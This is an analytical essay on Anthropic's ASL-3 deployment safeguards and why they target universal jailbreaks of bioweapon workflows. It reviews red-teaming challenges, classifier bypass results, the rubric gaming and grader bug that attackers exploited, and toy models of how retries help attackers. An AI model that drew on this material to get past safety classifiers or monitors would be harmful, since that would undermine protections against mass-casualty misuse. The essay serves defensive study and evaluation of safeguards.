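# Why Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards target universal jailbreaks on complete bioweapons projects

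## The policy and the terms behind the decision

The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment safeguards are meant to keep people from using AI models to build mass-casualty weapons. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, first applied them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that they should stop the model from assisting with "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an end-to-end workflow is the whole chain of steps from planning to a usable weapon. The safeguards target only help that adds to what people can already do without a large language model. Anthropic said they do not aim to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons, to withstand jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) that work on only a few questions, or to hide single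 facts that anyone can look up. At launch, the system's central filters covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

This scope followed from a commitment Anthropic made in 2023 and reworded in 2024, and from how the company interpreted that commitment in 2025.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the CBRN-3 threshold

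The commitment is in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the training or delaying the release of new models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level of risk. That version covered only catastrophes, which it defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic (2026) issued a third version in February 2026 and describes the policy as voluntary. Under the 2025 version, the company's own board had to approve changes, in consultation with an external body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

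Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level has a deployment standard, which governs how people use the model, and a security standard, which governs the protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run the model without safeguards. Until Opus 4, every Claude model ran under ASL-2. Since the policy's October 2024 revision, a model must move up when it reaches a "capability threshold", which Anthropic (2024) defined as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards would leave meaningfully more risk.

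The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force when the model came out, defines it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic tied ASL-3 to this threshold because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same rate. The name CBRN-3 dates from March 2025, when version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

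Anthropic decides whether a model has reached CBRN-3 by comparing what a would-be attacker could achieve with full access to the model against what the same person could achieve with the online resources of 2023. In both cases the attacker has funding and up to a year, and starts with no specialised expertise. The difference is the model's uplift. The fixed date keeps current chatbots out of the baseline. Otherwise, each company could excuse its own model by pointing to its rivals' models. Anthropic had already ruled out that argument in 2023 to avoid what it called a race to the bottom.

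In footnotes to version 2.2, Anthropic conceded that the comparison in this definition is hard to make in practice and that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of capabilities that would trigger stronger measures, but treats the list as sensitive. It planned to share the list only with organisations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so outsiders cannot apply the threshold themselves.

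### Why refusal training was not enough

Under ASL-2, much of the protection came from refusal training, in which Anthropic trained the model to decline requests for help in causing harm. This protection is within the model itself, so a prompt that gets the model to comply removes it.

Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, while a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. A prompt contorted enough to get past the safeguards also often makes the model's answers vague or wrong. The most important term in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is therefore the "highly effective universal jailbreak", which works across questions and still leaves the answers specific, detailed and correct. Anthropic treated both properties as matters of degree. A jailbreak gives more uplift the more universal it is and the less it damages the answers.

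Testers judge how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers by comparing them with those of a helpful-only model, a version without refusals or filters. The helpful-only model's answers represent the most an attacker could hope to gain. Anthropic also runs its threshold tests on models without safety mechanisms, because the RSP requires it to assume that someone may jailbreak a model or steal its weights. Refusal training therefore does not affect whether a model has crossed CBRN-3, only whether Anthropic may release a model that has.

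Refusal training had an obvious weakness as a defence for such a model, because training it to refuse more questions does little against a jailbreak that switches the refusals off. Anthropic wrote in its safeguards report that universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use" when it made the ASL-3 commitment. It said this was still true in May 2025 of most AI models that relied on refusals, and cited three research papers as examples. A novice with no talent for attacking AI systems could find a jailbreak online, copy it, and then ask the model one question after another. Anthropic expected a novice's weapon project to need dozens of such questions over weeks or months, so the novice would most likely rely on a single published prompt that unlocked answers to all of them.

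Anthropic's main addition under ASL-3 was a set of classifier guards, separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a defined class of content. An attacker has to get past the guards as well as the model's own refusals. Anthropic said any such system will inevitably produce some false positives, which are legitimate requests that get blocked. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both legitimate science and weapons work, so blocking a wider class of content stops more legitimate researchers.

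### From expert red-teaming to "persistent attempts"

The wording of the RSP's requirements changed a good deal between 2023 and 2025, but the policy never required that a model give no harmful answers.

The central test in the September 2023 policy was red-teaming, or simulated attack. World-class experts working with prompt engineers had to attack the system thoroughly and fail to extract information whose "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency" would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours for each topic area, and said it might add controlled experiments comparing people with and without access to the model. It also promised to patch newly discovered jailbreaks promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. Anthropic's announcement of the policy set a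 stricter bar, saying it would not deploy ASL-3 models if expert attackers found "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk". But the word "frequency" in the formal text suggests that the test was about sustained extraction, so a single leaked answer probably would not have counted as a failure.

The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced most of this with a general goal. Under the revision, Anthropic must evaluate whether its measures make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and it must satisfy seven criteria to show that they do. The table lists each criterion with the measures that Anthropic and the safeguards report matched to it for Opus 4.

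| Criterion | What Anthropic has to do | What it put forward for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it has sufficiently mapped the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system, and revise the map over time | Consultation with outside biosecurity experts; the detailed threat models stay internal |
| Defence in depth | Build a series of layers, each meant to catch what slips past the one before | Refusal training, classifier guards, later review of traffic, a bug bounty (payment for reported jailbreaks), threat intelligence |
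| Red-teaming | Demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to extract, consistently, information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe | Simulated attacks during research, before release and through the bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix breaches before they meaningfully help an adversary | Retraining the classifiers on machine-written variations of a reported jailbreak |
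| Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show that risk remains acceptable, and review that evidence regularly | Slower and stronger classifiers that check traffic afterwards, the bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Trusted users | Set criteria for giving vetted users a version with reduced safeguards, under other controls that give equal assurance | Manual vetting, then exemption from certain classifier blocks |
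| Third-party environments | Document how the model meets the other criteria on partners' platforms | The same guards and access controls on every platform; the documentation stays internal |

The new red-teaming criterion replaced world-class experts with attackers who have realistic resources, and it dropped the expected dozens of hours of red-teaming. Anthropic stated in a footnote that the criterion does not specify a number of hours, a level of access or a pass mark, because a principled pass mark would depend on factors such as how well the company monitors use and how fast it responds to jailbreaks. In its changelog, the company describes the new requirements as less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes. This makes some sense, because a count of red-teaming hours would not distinguish a system that can be jailbroken for an afternoon before someone repairs it from one that can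 be jailbroken for a year. But outsiders now had fewer fixed standards to hold the company to, though the earlier hours and patching times had been only expectations and examples.

Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, narrowed the security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders, but it left the October 2024 deployment wording and its footnote unchanged. When Anthropic released Opus 4, the governing phrase was therefore still "robust to persistent attempts", in which both adjectives are ambiguous. "Persistent" can describe an attacker who keeps trying until they get one answer, or one who needs answers month after month. "Robust" can mean that no attack ever succeeds, or that success is rare, difficult and short-lived.

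### How Anthropic read its own standard

Anthropic acknowledged in the safeguards report that people could reasonably interpret the ASL-3 Deployment Standard in more than one way. It chose a largely qualitative reading over a numerical target because, without solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks, it saw no way to confidently estimate the probability of a catastrophe or the expected damage. Its approach was to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and deploy CBRN weapons, then put significant obstacles in those paths. It judged the easy availability of universal jailbreaks to be by far the clearest of these paths, and took the standard's task to be ending that availability.

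Anthropic considered stricter readings of the RSP, under which it would have to guard against every path to harm, however improbable, or make its safeguards completely effective against the paths it had identified. It rejected them for two reasons. First, the RSP does not explicitly require either, and its provisions on rapid remediation and monitoring make sense only if some attacks will get through. Second, the RSP commits Anthropic to a "proportional" and "iterative" approach, which the company thought incompatible with extreme restrictions whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

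This argument is convincing against a demand for perfection, since a policy with a procedure for repairing breaches cannot assume there will be none. It is less helpful for deciding which paths to obstruct. The threat modelling criterion requires Anthropic to map the threats sufficiently, but whether it identified the most likely ones depends on threat models it has not published in detail. The decision was also internal. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy. That officer and the chief executive together make the final decision that the safeguards are sufficient, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

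### Opus 4 as a precaution

When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had not established that the model had crossed CBRN-3. The RSP requires Anthropic to act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below that threshold.

The preceding model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had met that test and was released under ASL-2, although it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. Anthropic then decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted them ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice refining them. The tests of Opus 4 made the case for these protections more urgent. The model clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some CBRN-related tasks, and some of the outside experts who red-teamed it reported that it performed qualitatively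 differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, tested alongside it, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

Anthropic's two accounts of the decision differ slightly in emphasis. In the announcement, Anthropic presented it as a proactive choice under a policy that allows the company to err on the side of caution. In the longer report, it wrote that the test results meant it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which under the RSP is enough to make the upgrade compulsory. In both accounts, Anthropic adopted the safeguards because it was uncertain whether Opus 4 could give a novice significant help towards a weapon. It explained that determining this takes longer as models approach a threshold, and it continued to evaluate Opus 4 after the release. It had ruled out a need for the stricter ASL-4 protections, and it left open a return to ASL-2 if the model turned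 out to fall short of CBRN-3.

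## Early 2025: testing whether a narrow domain could be defended

Classifier guards could meet the ASL-3 standard only if skilled attackers found them hard to bypass and ordinary users could still use the model. In the months before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's researchers tested both conditions on older models. They gave attackers a single goal, a universal jailbreak in one domain, and measured how far the attackers got and how long they took.

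### The invited red-teamers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards trained from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the model may and may not provide. A helpful-only model wrote example questions and answers for each item on the list, and the researchers expanded this set with translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak. They then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers, and the second can stop an answer partway. If the threat changes, the researchers can edit the list and retrain without collecting new data by hand.

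To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and counted 183 as active participants. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten fixed questions about CBRN weapons, which the researchers had chosen so that the answers would not be hazardous. They received a description of how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 per report. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours matches the low end of that range. The estimate also relies on participants' own reports of their hours, so it may be too high.

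For each question, a language model wrote a rubric listing specific details that recurred in a helpful-only model's answers. Another language model counted how many of those details a red-teamer's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer, and a jailbreak was universal if it passed on all ten questions. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

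None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of a helpful-only answer, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. One report had seemed to pass on all ten, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the guard had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this error against the classifiers, although an attacker could have exploited it just as well. By May 2025 Anthropic had said it would treat such failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

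The result depends on how the researchers defined a universal jailbreak. They required it to work on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain, and nine reports came fairly close by passing on at least seven of ten. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog at the time that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection. The questions also varied considerably in difficulty. Only four reports passed on the hardest one, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so someone whose project depended on the easier questions would have faced a weaker defence. But Sharma and colleagues believed that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied. The most successful participants had mostly exploited the rubric, for instance with very long answers that gained points because of their length.

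The guards did much more than refusal training. The researchers replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts and found that a helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this only to about 14%, while adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. (The starting figure is low probably because red-teamers had reworded many questions until they were no longer very harmful.)

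But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had designed it and set its thresholds to favour robustness, and universal jailbreaks are much easier to stop with a filter that blocks so much traffic.

### Cutting the refusals

Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons only. They greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, and trained the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. They tested it on thousands of machine-generated jailbreak prompts, including kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper.

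The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. These figures made a narrow filter look practical, though no human attackers had yet targeted the new version.

The classifiers also blocked chemistry questions more often than the average suggests. On real user questions about chemistry, they blocked a further 3.4% beyond what the model itself refused. They wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier chemistry benchmark. Although the classifiers targeted only one class of weapon, they had trouble telling advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues expected the problem to shrink as models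 improved.

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader showed them whether each answer passed. Of the almost 14,000 people who tried, 339 got past the first question, and those 339 spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge in total.

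For the first five days, nobody passed all eight questions. Four participants passed them all in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged that only one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline, because the participant had supplied parts of the answer to the last question and reworked the method for some others. It ruled that the remaining two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak, although they had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. This distinction makes sense if the main worry is a single prompt that novices can copy from the internet, but it offers less reassurance about a skilled attacker working alone, who only needs the answers.

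In its safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that the four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average. The sample is very small, and the average leaves out everyone who failed, including anyone who would have needed longer than the week the challenge lasted.

However, the task was probably easier than a real attack. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, whereas in normal operation it could have fixed a weakness once it noticed one. Participants also relied heavily on constant feedback from the grader. Those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of grading, and those who had seven answers still needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth. A novice with no grader would have to try an answer to find out whether it was right.

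### How much detail the jailbreaks lost

The challenge also produced some evidence on the quality of jailbroken answers. Anthropic published the average rubric scores of the answers that passed, alongside those of answers from a helpful-only model.

| Question | Pass mark | Average passing jailbreak | Average helpful-only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
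| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained roughly 60% to 75% of the detail of the helpful-only ones. Anthropic took this as a sign that many jailbreaks damage a model's answers, but acknowledged that a large part of the gap probably arose because participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. The scores fit that explanation well, since the average on six questions is within 0.2 points of the pass mark. The table is therefore weak evidence of how much detail a determined attacker could have extracted.

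A later test avoids this problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA questions under two jailbreaks that could get past the earlier guards. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An internal Anthropic trial of another working jailbreak also suggested a loss of capability. The size of the loss varies, however, and Cunningham and colleagues thought attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce capability less.

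Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to show why losing some detail in the answers could matter, assuming that a project fails if any one of its steps fails. They assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they gave an attacker facing the guards a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, an attacker with a helpful-only model succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), and one facing the guards succeeds about twice in a million attempts (0.77⁵⁰). In their own simulation, the guards reduced the chance of success by a median of about 100,000-fold.

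The paper presents this as an illustration, and it should not carry much weight as an estimate. It assumes that the steps are independent and that a novice cannot recover from a bad answer by asking again. Most of the effect comes from the number of steps. With five steps instead of 50, the same assumptions reduce the attacker's chances only about threefold.

### Repairing breaches after the fact

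Some jailbreaks would get through, so Anthropic also needed to know how quickly it could block them. Its method, retraining the classifiers on machine-written variations of a reported jailbreak, came from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's experiments, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations for each of six types of attack. Given one example of each type, the best defence cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions of those attacks by a factor of more than 15.

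Peng and colleagues noted that rapid repair works better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, because the developer has time to act before the harm is done. If a single answer can cause great harm, a repair comes too late. Rapid repair therefore fits a policy aimed at long weapons projects much better than one aimed at every harmful answer.

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from the invited red-teamers. It split the prompts in two by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier ones, and tested it on the later ones. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into production could take days.

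The repair raised false positives on the biology part of GPQA from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic thought that more training examples of harmless advanced biology could fix this. The test somewhat favoured the defence. Both halves of the data came from the same bounty programme, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than attacks from new people would. Anthropic also already had the earlier attacks, whereas in practice it would first have to detect them.

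### Universality as a yardstick

These experiments were possible because testers can measure progress toward a universal jailbreak. With a fixed list of questions and a pass mark, the researchers could measure how much of the list an attacker had unlocked and how many hours it had taken. Under a standard of "no harmful answers", the prototype would have failed at the first bad answer, leaving them little to compare afterwards. They could also pay people in proportion to their progress, and by May 2025 Anthropic was using the 50-hour figure to judge whether its standing bounty paid enough.

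Anthropic's researchers later used the same test to compare successive generations of safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues kept the format of eight questions, with a pass mark of half the detail in a helpful-only model's answers. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against their version of the early-2025 design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one against a redesigned classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the production version in about 1,736 hours. Anthropic estimated that the production version required about 1% extra computation. The researchers also began to classify any attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability", which partly meets Willison's objection.

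The measure still depends on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in one intermediate version, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The main weakness of the early-2025 evidence for Opus 4 was that it came from different systems. The public challenge used questions about chemical weapons, while the guards on Opus 4 covered biological ones. Anthropic also deployed smaller classifiers than it had tested in the challenge and wanted them to block fewer legitimate requests, so it warned that they might be less robust. It therefore ran separate tests on the release version before launch. Another weakness was that attackers had little practice against classifier guards, which few AI models used in early 2025. Anthropic expected attackers to adapt and its own defences to improve, but did not predict which side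 would gain more.

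## May 2025: the argument from long projects to universal jailbreaks

The tests of early 2025 measured how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak, but did not test whether a would-be attacker without one would fail to make a weapon. Anthropic relied on an argument for that, which it set out in the two reports it published alongside Claude Opus 4. It argued that making such a weapon takes weeks or months and often fails, so a beginner would need dozens of answers along the way. It concluded that only a jailbreak that keeps working from one question to the next, without degrading the answers, could supply them.

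### What counts as added harm

The argument covers only the harm that AI adds. Anthropic had read the ASL-3 Deployment Standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a CBRN weapon. In a footnote, it counted only the increase in harm over a world in which attackers had just the sorts of tools that existed in 2023. A model adds no harm in this sense if it gives an answer that someone could have found with a search engine that year.

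The red-teaming criterion in Anthropic's RSP requires that attackers be highly unlikely to "consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". By May 2025 those tools included rival chatbots, but Anthropic left them out of the comparison by using the same 2023 baseline as in its capability threshold. The word "consistently" gives some support to Anthropic's focus on sustained help, since a person who extracts one answer and then gets stuck has not elicited information consistently.

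### Long, failure-prone projects

Anthropic drew the facts behind its argument from outside experts. It consulted people with long experience in biosecurity, including some from the consulting firm Deloitte and from SecureBio, an organisation that designs tests of AI models' knowledge of virology. It also drew on a Frontier Model Forum workshop with a broader group. Anthropic described the processes behind these weapons as "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure", and added that they often have one or more bottleneck steps. It concluded that most of the ways AI could add to CBRN risk involve help with long processes over repeated exchanges.

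A long project leads a beginner to ask many questions mainly when steps fail. Without failures, a beginner could in principle follow a good set of instructions to the end. But when a step goes wrong, someone without training does not know why, and a written protocol rarely covers the particular mistake. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) gives the fullest account of this. Anthropic wrote there that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website cannot help in real time when someone runs into difficulties. A sufficiently advanced model might point to reliable information, supply practical know-how that is otherwise hard to find, and interpret data as it comes in. On this view, the model improves on the tools of 2023 mostly by providing continuing help, which a person gets only by coming back with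 more questions.

Anthropic said that its first classifiers covered only biological weapons, but otherwise withheld details of the threat models it had prioritized, to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely. This is reasonable, since a ranked list of the most feasible paths would help people who want to build these weapons. But as a result, the most precise figures in the public reports for the central premise are "dozens of queries" and "weeks to months". Outsiders cannot see how many answers each path requires, how far the experts agreed, or how many of the answers a determined beginner could find elsewhere.

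### Why the dangerous jailbreak is universal

Sharma and colleagues had already set out the step from many questions to universal jailbreaks in January 2025. They thought that a model would give a non-expert significant uplift only under three conditions:

- the person can obtain accurate information reliably, because non-experts usually cannot check scientific claims for themselves;
- the model helps with the vast majority of the separate questions on which the person needs guidance;
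- the answers are detailed, correct and specific.

They then defined a universal jailbreak as one that meets all three conditions. A jailbreak that unlocks one question in five leaves a beginner stuck on the other four, and one that produces muddled answers may be worse than no jailbreak, because the beginner will act on those answers. By May, Anthropic had condensed the conditions into the term "highly effective universal jailbreak".

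The argument also depends on how many people have access to such a jailbreak. In the changelog to version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic said that the threats behind CBRN-3 involve large numbers of users with access to unguarded models. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft of the model's weights to give that many people access. Anthropic treated a publicly known jailbreak as the most important case because any potential attacker could find it with a web search, whereas a private method would help only the person who had it.

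It also considered other routes to sustained help and judged them unlikely. An attacker might discover a universal jailbreak alone, but would have to find it long before bounty participants, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online did, since Anthropic could start repairs once it learned of the method. An attacker might buy one, but the seller would have to find customers who would not reveal it to claim the bounty, and the purchase would add to the buyer's risk of detection. The remaining routes were abusing a vetted customer's exemption from the classifiers and using stolen weights.

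Anthropic also listed a route that needs no jailbreak, in which someone asks harmless-looking questions whose answers together advance a weapon project. It called this unlikely because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts. A design goal is weaker evidence than the red-teaming results Anthropic had for jailbreaks.

### A worked example with 40 answers

A toy model shows how strongly the conclusion depends on the number of answers. All of its figures are invented for illustration.

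Suppose that a project needs 40 answers from the model and fails if any one is missing. An attacker with a good universal jailbreak that gets a usable answer 98% of the time has a 0.98⁴⁰ chance of getting all 40, or about 45%. For an attacker with a patchy jailbreak that works 30% of the time, the chance is 0.3⁴⁰, which is practically zero. The good jailbreak is only about three times as likely to work on a single question, but it is the only one that gives an attacker a realistic chance of completing the project. If projects really worked this way, Anthropic could let many patchy jailbreaks through and still stop nearly every project.

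However, an attacker who fails can ask again. With ten tries per question, the patchy jailbreak produces at least one usable answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The chance of getting usable answers to all 40 questions rises to 32%, not far below the chance with the good jailbreak. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of tries and for shorter projects.

| Tries per question | Chance of one given answer | All 40 answers | All 10 answers | All 3 answers |
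|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 3% |
| 3 | 66% | practically 0 | 1.5% | 28% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.06% | 16% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 32% | 75% | 92% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 99% | 99.8% |

The patchy jailbreak does better with 20 tries per question than the good one does with a single try. Universality therefore matters only if retrying has some disadvantage for the attacker, such as delay or the risk of a ban.

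Bans can restore the gap between the two jailbreaks on a long project. At the patchy jailbreak's 30% success rate, 40 answers take about 133 attempts on average, of which about 93 fail. If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban that ends the project, and the attacker otherwise retries without limit, the chance of getting a given answer before being banned is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 90%. The chance of getting all 40 is roughly 1%. The good jailbreak, which rarely fails and so rarely risks a ban, still succeeds about 96% of the time. Bans have much less effect on a short project. An attacker who needs only three answers still gets them about 72% of the time with the patchy jailbreak, because three answers take only about seven failures.

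The model underestimates the defence in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker can recognise a usable answer. An attacker who gets a refusal knows to try again, but one who gets a plausible wrong answer may not notice the error, which is why Sharma and colleagues included a reliability condition. A beginner with ten different answers to the same question may have no way to pick the good one. Retries therefore help the attacker much more when safeguards block answers than when the jailbreak degrades them.

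The count of 40 answers probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. Since Anthropic measures harm against the tools of 2023, only answers that the attacker could not have found with those tools should count towards the 40. An attacker may ask dozens of questions but need the model for only a few. Anthropic's remark about bottleneck steps strengthens this objection. If most of the difficulty lies in one or two bottlenecks, help with those might be enough, and the project would look more like the three-answer case. But getting past a single bottleneck could take dozens of failed attempts and follow-up questions. The public evidence does not show which is more typical.

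### What a retry costs

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) set out a more formal version of this reasoning in the same month. The team included researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. This one is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help beginners cause large-scale harm.

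Their model measures the cost of safeguards in time. Red-teamers work through a representative list of harmful requests, and the developer records the total time they have spent on evading the safeguards by the time they have succeeded on r requests. Call this E(r). If an attacker with an unguarded model makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days. The model assumes that the attacker's chance of success, p, depends only on how many requests the attacker has completed, so that:

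p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The safeguards thus stretch out the project without changing what the attacker learns from it. Clymer and colleagues then calculate the expected damage per year as:

Risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. Uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model. In this account, safeguards lower the risk only because some attackers run out of time or patience before they finish.

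The public challenge gives a rough estimate of E(r). Participants who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth. If every answer in the 40-answer project took three hours, the attacker would spend 120 hours on jailbreaking, or three full working weeks. That is a real burden, and the actual time is probably longer, because three hours was the minimum and participants had an automatic grader to guide them. But the CBRN-3 threshold assumes an attacker with up to a year, who may be willing to spend three weeks on jailbreaking. In that case, the time required would not be a sufficient obstacle, and the defence would also have to rely on bans and repairs.

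In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer checks users' identities so that someone it has banned will struggle to open a new account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around those checks, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamers' total for each ban they would have received. By contrast, Anthropic did not estimate in its safeguards report how soon it would ban a user whose requests kept triggering the classifiers. It put more weight on finding and repairing jailbreaks.

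Long projects also give the developer time to repair its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took about three months to rise above the developer's limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within a few days. Clymer and colleagues wrote that this kind of argument is difficult to make for threats that need only a few requests, and they left fast-moving threats as an open problem.

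Their work shows where the argument is most fragile, but it does not provide independent evidence that weapons projects are long, because they assume that no beginner succeeds in less than two weeks. They describe their approach as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they believe a developer can choose cautious values.

### A plan made in one session

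Anthropic had doubts about the premise that a long project requires prolonged use of the model. In its safeguards report, it acknowledged that a non-expert might use the model briefly to construct a plan that gives large uplift, then carry it out over weeks or months without the model. Most of the obstacles that build up over dozens of questions, such as repeated jailbreaking, the risk of a ban and the chance that the jailbreak is patched halfway through, would then matter far less.

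Anthropic said that it could not confidently say how likely this was. But it argued that anyone with a realistic hope of success would have weeks or months to spend on the project, and would be far more likely to benefit from sustained advice than from a shorter exchange. It therefore "provisionally excluded" threats without sustained use of the model from its main analysis, though it said its safeguards also reduced the risk from them.

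The reply is plausible as a comparison between sustained help and a single session. If projects fail in ways nobody can foresee, advice during the work is more useful than advice beforehand, and a person with months to spare has every reason to keep asking. But it does not show that a single session is of little use. Even if sustained help is much better than a plan, a plan could still be enough to turn some hopeless attempts into dangerous ones. Anthropic's own tests give some reason to worry about this. In some of them, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with an unguarded Claude 4 model wrote much better plans than those with only the internet. Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies for real attacks because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. The same difficulties would send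 a real attacker back to the model with more questions.

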